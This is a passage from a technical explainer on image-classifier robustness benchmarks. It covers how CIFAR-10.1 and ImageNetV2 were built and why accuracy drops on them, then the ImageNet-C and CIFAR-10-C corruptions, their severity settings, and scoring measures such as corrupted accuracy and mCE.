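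One of the researchers then acted as the student labellers, looking at the existing CIFAR-10 photographs for each term and following the original instruction sheet to pick about 9,000 candidates from images not used in CIFAR-10. A second researcher acted as Krizhevsky's group and removed candidates that were unclear or broke the rules. The researchers drew about 2,000 photographs at random from the rest, in the right proportions, and replaced any near-duplicates of each other or of CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete, so the classifiers' mistakes could not influence the selection.

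The new test set is small partly because some search terms had few suitable photographs left, and a larger set would have needed more of the doubtful ones. Ships make up 8% of it instead of 10%, but classifiers scored nearly the same on a version with exactly 200 photographs per class.

To build ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 images, ten per class, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with upload dates close to those of the original ImageNet images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 images and selected the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid included some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for ImageNet and choose new images to match.

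### Lower scores in almost the same order

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1. The table lists seven of the models Recht and colleagues tested, from the best to one of the weakest, which uses random features instead of a deep network. The last column comes from a straight line they fitted to the results for all the models.

| Model | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%), with 95% interval | Drop (points) | Fitted line (%) |
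|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 (94.5–96.4) | 2.9 | 93.6 |
| Shake-Shake 64d with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 (91.8–94.1) | 4.1 | 91.4 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 (88.3–91.0) | 6.2 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 (83.5–86.7) | 8.3 | 85.3 |
| VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 (83.2–86.4) | 8.1 | 84.5 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 (75.7–79.3) | 11.0 | 76.9 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 (71.1–75.1) | 12.5 | 72.0 |

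The ranking barely changed. The best model stayed first, and none of these seven moved more than two places in the full list. The fitted line is

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.69\times\text{old accuracy}-72.7$$

with both accuracies in percent. For Wide ResNet-28-10 it gives $1.69\times 95.9-72.7=89.4$, and the measured accuracy was 89.7%. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.63 to 1.76.

On ImageNetV2, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points. The model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The slope was 1.11 (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19). Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five most probable. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress.

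### Why a slope above one counts against overfitting

Later networks have a larger advantage over earlier ones on the new photographs than on the old test photographs, so the slope is above one. PyramidNet, for example, beats ResNet-110 by 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 10.3 points on CIFAR-10.1. If much of the later networks' advantage had been specific to the old photographs, it should have shrunk on the new ones.

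This argument is a little weaker than it looks, because a harder test tends to produce a slope above one anyway. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a model that is nearly perfect on the old test has more room to improve on the new one. The slope could therefore be above one even with some adaptive overfitting.

A different scale removes most of this effect. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits better after a probit transformation, which turns each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2). They also describe a simple model that would produce such a line. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each classifier has a skill $s$. The classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative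 normal curve. Its accuracy over the whole test set is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier should lose the same amount on the probit scale. The seven models in the table lose between 0.42 and 0.47, and the best model loses the same amount as random features (0.45). A larger adaptivity gap would make the later networks lose more, and there is no sign of that.

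Recht and colleagues point out that adaptivity could still have caused a similar drop in accuracy for every model, which would not affect the slope. Another of their experiments makes a large drop from adaptivity unlikely on CIFAR-10. They moved the original test photographs into the training set, held out a fifth of the training photographs for testing, and retrained three networks. They repeated this five times with a different fifth held out each time. Wide ResNet-28-10 scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the held-out photographs, compared with 95.7% on the original test set, and the other two networks also did about as well as before. If tuning had fitted these designs closely to the 10,000 original test photographs, they should have done worse on the held-out ones. The check isn't perfect, since some researchers had probably tuned on parts of the training set as well.

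### The search for a cause

The remaining explanation is the distribution gap, but for CIFAR-10 nobody has identified what makes the new photographs harder. Recht and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Near-duplicates in the original test set accounted for about 0.6 points of an 8-point drop, even under a broad definition of a duplicate. Retuning a VGG network's learning rate and two other settings raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new photographs to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%, though 1,000 photographs are a small addition to a training set of 50,000.

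They also trained networks to tell which of the two test sets a photograph came from. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval that included 50%. Networks trained on 3,200 examples evidently could not reliably detect what makes the new photographs harder to classify.

The new photographs may not be harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the photographs that were hardest for the models, about 5% of each test set, without knowing which set each came from. On average, they did 0.8 points better on the new ones. This is weak evidence because it covers only 115 new photographs, and Recht and colleagues call the study preliminary. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reported that no known model matched human robustness on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2.

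The cause is clearer for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same Flickr images, choosing images that more of the workers had selected. Accuracy on ImageNetV2, which has an average selection frequency of 0.73, was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on the set with an average of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on the set with an average of 0.93. The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets, so the choice of which correctly labelled images to include changed accuracy by about 14 points.

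### Noise in the selection of ImageNetV2

By these measurements, ImageNetV2 should have been about as easy as the original ImageNet, whose average selection frequency was 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise had made the two datasets look more closely matched than they were.

They explain it with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. Those ten flips can't distinguish the fair coins that were kept from the coins that always land heads, but another ten soon would. A selection frequency based on ten workers is noisy in the same way. Many of the Flickr images had low true frequencies, while the original ImageNet images had already been through a selection process. A Flickr image with a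 measured frequency of 75% is therefore more likely to have scored that high partly by luck than an ImageNet image with the same measurement.

Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of the bias. They assume that true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for Flickr and $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ for ImageNet. After matching with $n$ workers per image, the new test set is a mixture:

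$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

where each $p$ is the distribution of true frequencies in that source. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the mixture has the distribution of the unfiltered Flickr images. With 40 workers, this falls to 9%.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both test sets to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures were higher than before, probably because these workers were more reliable than the earlier ones, but the workers couldn't tell which test set an image came from. The bias also appears in Recht and colleagues' data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to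 14 points.

They then estimated how accurate the models would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched the original's. Reweighting the images by the new measurements cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Measurements from forty workers are still noisy, so they corrected for the noise in two ways. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one measurement at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 (±1.5). By the fitted model, the selection of images explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

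Recht and colleagues had already proposed that the new images were slightly harder, and this correction supports that and offers a reason for it. It also weakens their argument from the slope, which falls from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09) in Engstrom and colleagues' analysis. A slope of one still means that gains on the old test carry over in full, but the interval extends down to 0.92, so a small amount of adaptive overfitting is possible. The remaining 3.6 points could come from such overfitting, from another difference between the images, or from bias that the correction missed, such as some workers selecting more images than others regardless of content.

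*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) instead attributes a substantial part of the drop to images with several valid labels. ImageNetV2 has more of these images, and ordinary scoring accepts only one label for each. The two explanations may overlap, because workers might be less likely to select a cluttered image for any one class.

Neither result applies directly to CIFAR-10.1. Recht and colleagues matched its images to CIFAR-10 by search term, which they knew exactly, so they had no noisy worker votes to correct for. But choosing clear photographs also required judgement, and their second reviewer may have been slightly more lenient than Krizhevsky's group.

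### Why reuse has done so little harm

The 1,000 guessing programs in the example made unrelated mistakes, but real classifiers make similar ones. Mania and colleagues showed that this similarity makes reusing a test set less likely to produce misleading scores. If two networks are right and wrong on nearly the same images, a test set that happens to favor one also favors the other, so trying the second adds little chance of a misleading score.

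Among 66 ImageNet models, any two were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For 50,000 test images and models with 75.6% accuracy, the standard calculation guarantees with 95% probability that 257,397 models chosen in advance would all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Taking the models' similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, which is only roughly true.

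CIFAR-10 networks are even more alike. Mania and colleagues ran an automatic search for network designs and compared 20 of the resulting networks, which had an average accuracy of 96.8%. Pairs of these networks were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent.

There are other likely reasons. Recht and colleagues mention work by Blum and Hardt, who showed that a test set stays reliable for longer if researchers react only to scores that beat the previous best, as they often do. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes an approach by Arora and Zhang, who estimate overfitting from how much information is needed to describe a model to an expert who has seen no test-set results. A design that can be described briefly can contain few details that suit particular test images.

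Machine learning competitions provide more evidence. Entrants on Kaggle, a website that hosts them, see their scores on a public test set, but a private test set determines the final ranking. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a study by Roelofs and colleagues that found public rankings predicted private ones remarkably well, despite the risk of overfitting when thousands of teams compete.

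### CIFAR-10.2

*CIFAR 10.2*, by Lu, Nott and colleagues, is another replication drawn from Tiny Images, with 10,000 training photographs and 2,000 test photographs. Researchers can use the training photographs to check whether a network does better on the new test set after training on images from the same collection effort. If it does, the new images differ from the old ones in a way that a network can learn.

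*Deephys* (2023) found accuracy about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, and many mislabelled and difficult images among those that the network confused. A drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 is therefore partly due to wrong labels, but the dataset is still useful for comparing classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) tested many CIFAR-10 models and found that accuracy on the original test set explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy on both CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Similar linear relationships appear for many other kinds of distribution shift, though not all.

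### Using a new test set

The repository for *CIFAR-10.1* contains two versions, v4 and v6. Version v4 is the first on which Recht and colleagues ran any classifier, so its contents do not depend on the classifiers they tested. Anyone publishing a score should state which version they used. The new photographs are meant to test classifiers on images that played no part in their development, so they should not be used for tuning.

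With 2,000 photographs, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 90% runs from 88.6% to 91.3%. A drop has sampling error from both test sets. For Wide ResNet-28-10, the standard error of the drop is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.959\times0.041}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.897\times0.103}{2{,}000}}\approx0.0071$$

or 0.71 points, which gives a 95% interval of 4.8 to 7.6 points for the 6.2-point drop. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller test set.

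Comparing two classifiers on CIFAR-10.1 calls for the paired test described earlier. If 100 of the 2,000 photographs are classified correctly by only one of them, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 points, so a gain of less than about one point could easily be chance. In 2018, Recht and colleagues found that adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised its accuracy by only 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 but by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.1. The larger gain amounts to about 30 photographs, and whether it exceeds chance depends on how many photographs only one of the two networks classified correctly.

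A drop in accuracy does not by itself show that anyone overfitted the old test set. Random features, which had far less tuning than the networks, lost more points than any other classifier in the table. The fitted line allows the comparison that matters, between a classifier's score on the new images and the scores of others with the same clean accuracy. Scoring above the line is called effective robustness.

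The straight line becomes unreliable for the best current models. It gives only 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 for a classifier with perfect clean accuracy, and PyramidNet was already 1.9 points above the line. For a model with 99.6% clean accuracy, the line gives 95.6%, while subtracting 0.45 on the probit scale gives 98.6%. Both figures are extrapolations, but the second is more plausible. A score of 98% on CIFAR-10.1 from such a model would not be evidence of unusual robustness.

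## How the corrupted test sets are made

A program makes each picture in a corrupted test set from an ordinary test photograph, so, unlike the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1, it differs from the original in a known way. ImageNet-C applies 75 corruptions (15 types at five severities) to the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use to test ImageNet models, which makes 3.75 million pictures.

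### The 15 corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich sort the corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital damage. For each corruption, the table lists the real effect they say it imitates and what the program does to the pixels. The operations come from YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the released code.

| Group | Corruption | Imitates | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | Adds a random amount to every colour value |
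| | Shot noise | Light arriving as separate particles | Redraws each value as if the camera had counted only a few particles |
| | Impulse noise | Bit errors | Sets a random share of the values to zero or the maximum |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A picture out of focus | Averages the pixels in a small disc |
| | Glass blur | A frosted window | Blurs, shuffles neighbouring pixels, blurs again |
| | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | Averages pixels along a short line |
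| | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards the object | Averages the picture with enlarged copies of itself |
| Weather | Snow | Snowfall | Whitens the picture and adds random specks, smeared into streaks |
| | Frost | Ice on a lens or window | Adds part of a photograph of frost |
| | Fog | Fog | Adds a random cloud pattern and reduces contrast |
| | Brightness | Changing daylight | Brightens every pixel by the same amount |
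| Digital | Contrast | Lighting and the object's own colour | Moves every value towards the picture's average |
| | Elastic transform | Stretched or squeezed regions | Skews the picture, then shifts pixels in a smooth random pattern |
| | Pixelation | An enlarged low-resolution picture | Shrinks the picture and enlarges it again |
| | JPEG compression | Lossy file compression | Saves the picture at low quality and reopens it |

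Some of these imitations are rough. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the program has no information about distance, so it adds its cloud pattern to near and distant objects alike. The brightness corruption only brightens images and the contrast corruption only lowers contrast, so the set imitates no feature of a badly underexposed photograph except its grain, which Gaussian noise adds.

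### Three corruptions in detail

These are the settings in YAMLE's code for three of the corruptions, from severity 1 to severity 5:

| Corruption | Setting | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation σ | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Motion blur | Radius / spread, in pixels | 10/3, 15/5, 15/8, 15/12, 20/15 | 6/1, 6/1.5, 6/2, 8/2, 9/2.5 |
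| JPEG compression | Quality | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 |

For Gaussian noise, the program puts the colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds $\sigma z$ to each value $x$, where $z$ is a new random draw from a standard normal distribution, and cuts off anything outside the scale:

$$x'=\min\left(1,\max(0,\,x+\sigma z)\right)$$

At severity 5 on ImageNet, about 19% of the pixel values that started at the midpoint of the scale end up at 0 or 1.

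Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a line. The weights follow a bell curve whose width is the spread in the table, and the radius determines how far the line extends. The program picks a random angle between −45 and 45 degrees for each picture.

The program applies JPEG compression by calling a standard image library. The library discards more fine detail at lower quality settings.

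### What a severity level means

A severity level is a row of settings that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose separately for each corruption, so level 3 of one corruption can be much stronger than level 3 of another. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the differences. They applied the corruptions to photographs from COCO, a collection for testing object detectors, with versions of the programs adapted to different picture sizes. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

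$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the clean and corrupted colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower PSNR means a bigger change, and 20 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 0.1.

| PSNR at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Motion blur | 23.8 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
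| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Elastic transform | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Saturate | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |

By this measure, the strongest JPEG compression changes a photograph less than the mildest Gaussian noise does. From level 1 to level 5, noise gets far stronger, but fog hardly changes.

But PSNR is a poor guide to difficulty. At severity 3, it ranks fog as more damaging than Gaussian noise. LPIPS, which compares pictures through a neural network's internal representations, gives the opposite order (0.31 for fog and 0.51 for noise, where higher means more different). Becker and colleagues use these figures to describe the strength of the corruptions and do not claim that they predict a model's errors.

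The elastic transform and saturate corruptions do not get steadily stronger as severity increases, and YAMLE's settings suggest why. On ImageNet-sized pictures, the elastic transform moves three reference points to skew the picture, shifting them by up to 10% of its width at severity 1 and up to 20% at severity 2. From severity 3, the limit drops to 2% and the transform adds finer ripples. Saturate drains colour at severities 1 and 2 and intensifies it from severity 3. A rise in a classifier's accuracy between two severity levels of either corruption therefore does not necessarily mean the test program has a bug.

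Real damage also varies at a fixed severity, so Hendrycks and Dietterich built in random variation where they could. For example, each picture gets its own fog pattern. In YAMLE's code, nine of the 15 corruptions involve chance: the three kinds of noise, glass blur, motion blur, snow, frost, fog and elastic transform. The other six apply the same operation to every picture at a given severity.

### Pictures too damaged to recognise

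The original label becomes doubtful when an image is so damaged that nobody could tell what it shows. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range of damage as "from negligible to pulverizing".

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) built *SWORDBENCH* to test steering, which here means editing a vision model's internal representation of a picture to remove one feature, such as a watermark or a corruption. They left out severity 5 because they judged that it often obscures the object and makes classification impractical. CLIP, one of the models they tested, lost the most accuracy at this level.

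Their judgement is based on looking at example pictures, and a test with human viewers would be more convincing. Some corruptions are also much more destructive than others at severity 5, so dropping the whole level removes many pictures that people could still recognise. Anyone comparing a classifier with published results needs all five levels. Reporting accuracy at each level as well requires no extra testing and lets readers see how much of a difference comes from the most damaged pictures.

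### Four extra corruptions for tuning

Researchers who tune a method on the 15 test corruptions will overestimate its robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore provide one extra corruption per group for tuning:

- **Speckle noise** adds more noise to bright pixels than to dark ones.
- **Gaussian blur** averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives distant neighbours less weight.
- **Spatter** imitates rain or mud on the lens. In YAMLE's code it is water at severities 1 to 3 and mud at 4 and 5.
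- **Saturate** makes the picture more or less colourful, as photo editing often does.

A researcher can compare several training settings on the four extra corruptions and then test only the chosen one on the other 15. The two sets are not fully separate, since speckle noise is close to Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur is close to defocus blur. Settings that do well on the extra corruptions may do well on similar ones among the 15 for the same narrow reason.

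Researchers can also include the extra corruptions in a score by accident. Zaigrajew and colleagues, for instance, describe ImageNet-C as having 19 corruptions. An average over 19 is not comparable with the standard average over 15.

### CIFAR-10-C and its sister sets

CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. According to the download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption has one NumPy (.npy) file containing 50,000 pictures in order of severity. The first 10,000 are the test photographs at severity 1, and the last 10,000 are the same photographs at severity 5, so pictures 20,001 to 30,000 are at severity 3. A single file, labels.npy, holds the labels for all the others.

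CIFAR-10-C has 19 image files containing 950,000 images, of which 750,000 count towards the standard score. The standard score excludes the files for the four extra corruptions, which are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate. ImageNet-C keeps its extra corruptions in a separate archive called "extra", as the download list in Torch Uncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.classification.imagenet.imagenet_c* shows. CIFAR-10-C keeps them in the same folder as the others, so a program that averages over every image file in the folder will give the wrong standard score.

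CIFAR-10-C, whose pictures are 32×32, mostly uses much milder settings than ImageNet-C. Its strongest Gaussian noise (σ = 0.10) falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. Its strongest fog leaves a photograph with about 40% of its contrast, as does the mildest fog in ImageNet-C. Its heaviest JPEG compression (quality 40) is milder than the lightest in ImageNet-C (quality 25).

It makes sense to use milder corruptions on small images. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8×8 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 16 of them, compared with 784 in a 224×224 image. Losing the detail inside one block could remove an animal's whole head. Blur also has to spread over shorter distances for the same reason. At severities 1 to 3, the disc used for defocus blur covers a single pixel, and all the blurring comes from slightly smoothing the disc's edge. At severity 1, each pixel's original value has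 about 84% of the weight in the average that replaces it.

Motion blur shrank differently. At severity 5, its spread is 2.5 pixels in CIFAR-10-C, or 8% of the image's width, and 15 pixels in ImageNet-C, or 7% of a 224-pixel width. A severity level in CIFAR-10-C therefore has no fixed equivalent in ImageNet-C, and the order of difficulty of the corruptions can differ between the two sets.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made CIFAR-100-C, Tiny ImageNet-C (200 classes, 64×64 images), and two other versions of the full ImageNet-C, one with 64×64 images and one sized for Inception networks. The download page for *Tiny ImageNet-C and Tiny ImageNet-P* (2019) points to a newer version, so anyone publishing a score should state which version they used.

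MNIST-C, a corrupted version of the handwritten digits in MNIST, began with 31 candidate corruptions, including edge detection and superimposed zigzags. Each was set to a single strength that lowered accuracy but left the digit readable. Seven of the corruptions in MNIST-C are modified from ImageNet-C's.

### The image sequences of ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P to measure perturbation robustness, which is how stable a classifier's predictions are under small changes to an image. They turned each test photograph into a set of short sequences with more than 30 frames each. To keep the dataset manageable, they used only ten kinds of change: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sliding, rotating, tilting and scaling.

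In eight of the ten kinds of sequence, each frame slightly alters the one before it. A sliding sequence starts with the clean photograph and moves it from right to left, one pixel at a time. Even the last frame is a good picture, so a classifier's answer should rarely change along the way.

In the two noise sequences, the first frame is the clean photograph, and each later frame is the same photograph with its own faint noise. Random noise has no natural order, so predictions for the noisy frames are compared with the prediction for the clean frame, not with that for the previous frame as in the other sequences. The ImageNet-P scores are based on the flip probability, which is the share of comparisons in which the prediction changes.

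The sequences come as MP4 videos, and spatter is set aside for tuning. CIFAR-10-P, the small version, is 18.3 GB, about six times the size of CIFAR-10-C.

### Downloaded and regenerated files

Anyone with the code can corrupt the photographs while running the test, which avoids a large download. But Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly recommend downloading the corrupted images so that everyone tests on the same pictures (project README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*).

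ImageNet-C stores every picture as a lightly compressed JPEG, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage, and a picture with the JPEG corruption has been compressed twice. Corrupting pictures in memory gives different results because it skips the final compression. The difference is probably largest for noise, because JPEG compression alters the fine, irregular detail that noise consists of. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its files evidently hold raw pixel values. Its 950,000 pictures, at 3,072 bytes each, come to 2.9 GB, which is the size of the download.

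Random choices affect the results less than differences between programs do. A new set of fog clouds will change a classifier's answers on individual pictures, but most of those changes should average out over 50,000 pictures. Differences between programs do not average out, and they arise easily. YAMLE's developers, for example, replaced the image library that the original code used for motion blur. A comment in the new code describes a horizontal line of weights, but the code fills in a vertical one. Motion blur therefore smears pictures more vertically than the comment describes, and the snow, which uses the same function at right angles, streaks sideways. YAMLE's glass blur moves all the pixels at once, whereas the original loop moved them one after another and could carry a colour several steps. Its frost function stops with an error on ImageNet-sized pictures.

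TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers a regenerated ImageNet-C with fixed random choices, so its users share the same pictures. The first version of this dataset lacked some corruptions. The current default, 3.1.0, adds them and corrects the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing. The order matters because halving a picture's size after blurring it shrinks a ten-pixel blur radius to five. The same classifier may therefore score differently on the two versions, and neither can safely replace the original files when comparing with published results.

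### Grouping corruptions by cause

The four original groups are convenient but loosely defined. Brightness counts as weather, and "digital" covers anything from lost contrast to file compression. Becker and colleagues propose describing each corruption by its visual effect and the stage at which it arises. The four stages are the environment, the sensor and optics, the camera's image processing (including compression), and the transfer of data through the system. Combining the stages with the effects gives 12 groups.

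Noise and blur both go in the sensor and optics group. Snow, frost and fog stay together in the environment group, while brightness moves to illumination and exposure. The corruptions in the digital group (contrast, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic transform) each go to a different group.

Becker and colleagues object to grouping by appearance mainly because similar-looking damage can have different causes and behave differently. Defocus blur depends on the distance to the object, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and smoothing by the camera's software is often uniform across the picture. A model that accurately classifies images with the Gaussian blur of a standard test set may still fail on these other kinds. Assigning corruptions to groups takes some judgement, and Becker and colleagues settle mixed cases by convention.

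The 15 test corruptions cover only eight of the 12 groups in the new grouping, and saturate adds a ninth. None of the 19 corruptions covers objects blocking the lens, data transfer faults, or effects that only appear over time, such as flicker. Becker and colleagues tested object detectors on simulated camera and system faults from an earlier study and saw abrupt failures unlike those from the usual corruptions. They did not test classifiers, though a memory fault that scrambles an image would probably make it hard to classify.

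The choice of corruptions also determines what the headline score measures. Noise and blur make up seven of the 15 types, so nearly half of an unweighted average depends on sensor and optical damage. None of the types represents errors in transferring the image.

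## Computing and reading corruption scores

Testing a classifier on all of ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates, one for each corruption at each severity. Researchers combine these into a single score in different ways, so ResNet-50, a standard network, can have an "error" of 61% in one paper and 76.7% in another.

### Corrupted accuracy

The plainest score is an average. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of pictures that a classifier gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corrupted accuracy is

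$$1-\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}$$

On CIFAR-10-C, corrupted accuracy is the share of the 750,000 standard images that the classifier labels correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) uses this score for its public ranking of robust classifiers. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu et al., 2019) reports the same average as an error rate.

The score is less precise than the number of images suggests, because the 750,000 images are 75 versions each of only 10,000 photographs. For a corrupted accuracy of 73.5%, the usual formula with $n=750{,}000$ gives a standard error of 0.05 points. That formula treats the images as independent, but a photograph that is hard to recognise in fog is probably hard to recognise in snow as well. If a classifier always got either all 75 versions of a photograph right or all of them wrong, the standard error would be 0.44 points. The real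 standard error lies between these two figures. It can be calculated from the share of the 75 versions that the classifier gets right for each photograph, as the standard deviation of those 10,000 shares divided by 100, the square root of 10,000.

Scores also vary between training runs. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) repeats its CIFAR-10-C test with five training seeds and reports 95% intervals of ±1.96 standard errors. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the multiplier should be 2.78, which would make the intervals about 40% wider.

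### Corruption error and mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet. If $A_c(f)$ is the error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities, its corruption error (CE) is

$$\text{CE}_c(f)=\frac{A_c(f)}{A_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs. Lower is better for both measures, and papers usually multiply them by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on each CE and on the mCE.

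ResNet-50, for example, has a CE of 80 on Gaussian noise. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of those images on average over the five severities, so ResNet-50 misclassifies about $0.80\times 88.6=70.9\%$. The table gives the figures for all 15 corruptions, with ResNet-50's error calculated from its CE in the same way. The next part explains the last column.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
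|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 73 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 77 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 61 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 74 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 61 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 64 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 68 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 62 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 54 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 57 | 62 |
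| Contrast | 85.3 | 61 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic transform | 64.6 | 55 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 55 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 47 | 77 | 132 |

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but its plain average error is about 61%. Many papers print mCE with a percent sign, even though it is not the percentage of pictures a model gets wrong.

Computing an mCE doesn't require running AlexNet, because *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors to six decimal places. These errors apply only to ImageNet-C. They average 78.9% over the 15 corruptions, so multiplying an mCE by 0.789 gives roughly the plain average error. For ResNet-50 that comes to 60.5%, the same as the error in RobustBench's ImageNet table.

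Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness than on impulse noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness adds 1.6 times as much to the mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do. Any baseline can adjust the scale, but a different one would also change the weights, so two classifiers with similar scores and different weaknesses could swap ranks.

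### Relative mCE

A classifier with a low clean error starts with an advantage on corrupted pictures. The relative CE is meant to remove it by counting only the rise in error above the clean error $A_0$:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f)=\frac{A_c(f)-A_0(f)}{A_c(\text{AlexNet})-A_0(\text{AlexNet})}$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich write the relative corruption error with sums over the five severities, but their printed formula lacks a pair of brackets in each sum. The clean error has to be subtracted at each severity, not just once. The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption errors over the 15 corruptions.

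ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and AlexNet one of 43.5%. On Gaussian noise the relative CE is therefore

$$\frac{70.9-23.9}{88.6-43.5}=\frac{47.0}{45.1}\approx 1.04$$

or 104. Noise costs ResNet-50 slightly more accuracy than it costs AlexNet, although ResNet-50 still gets far more of the noisy pictures right.

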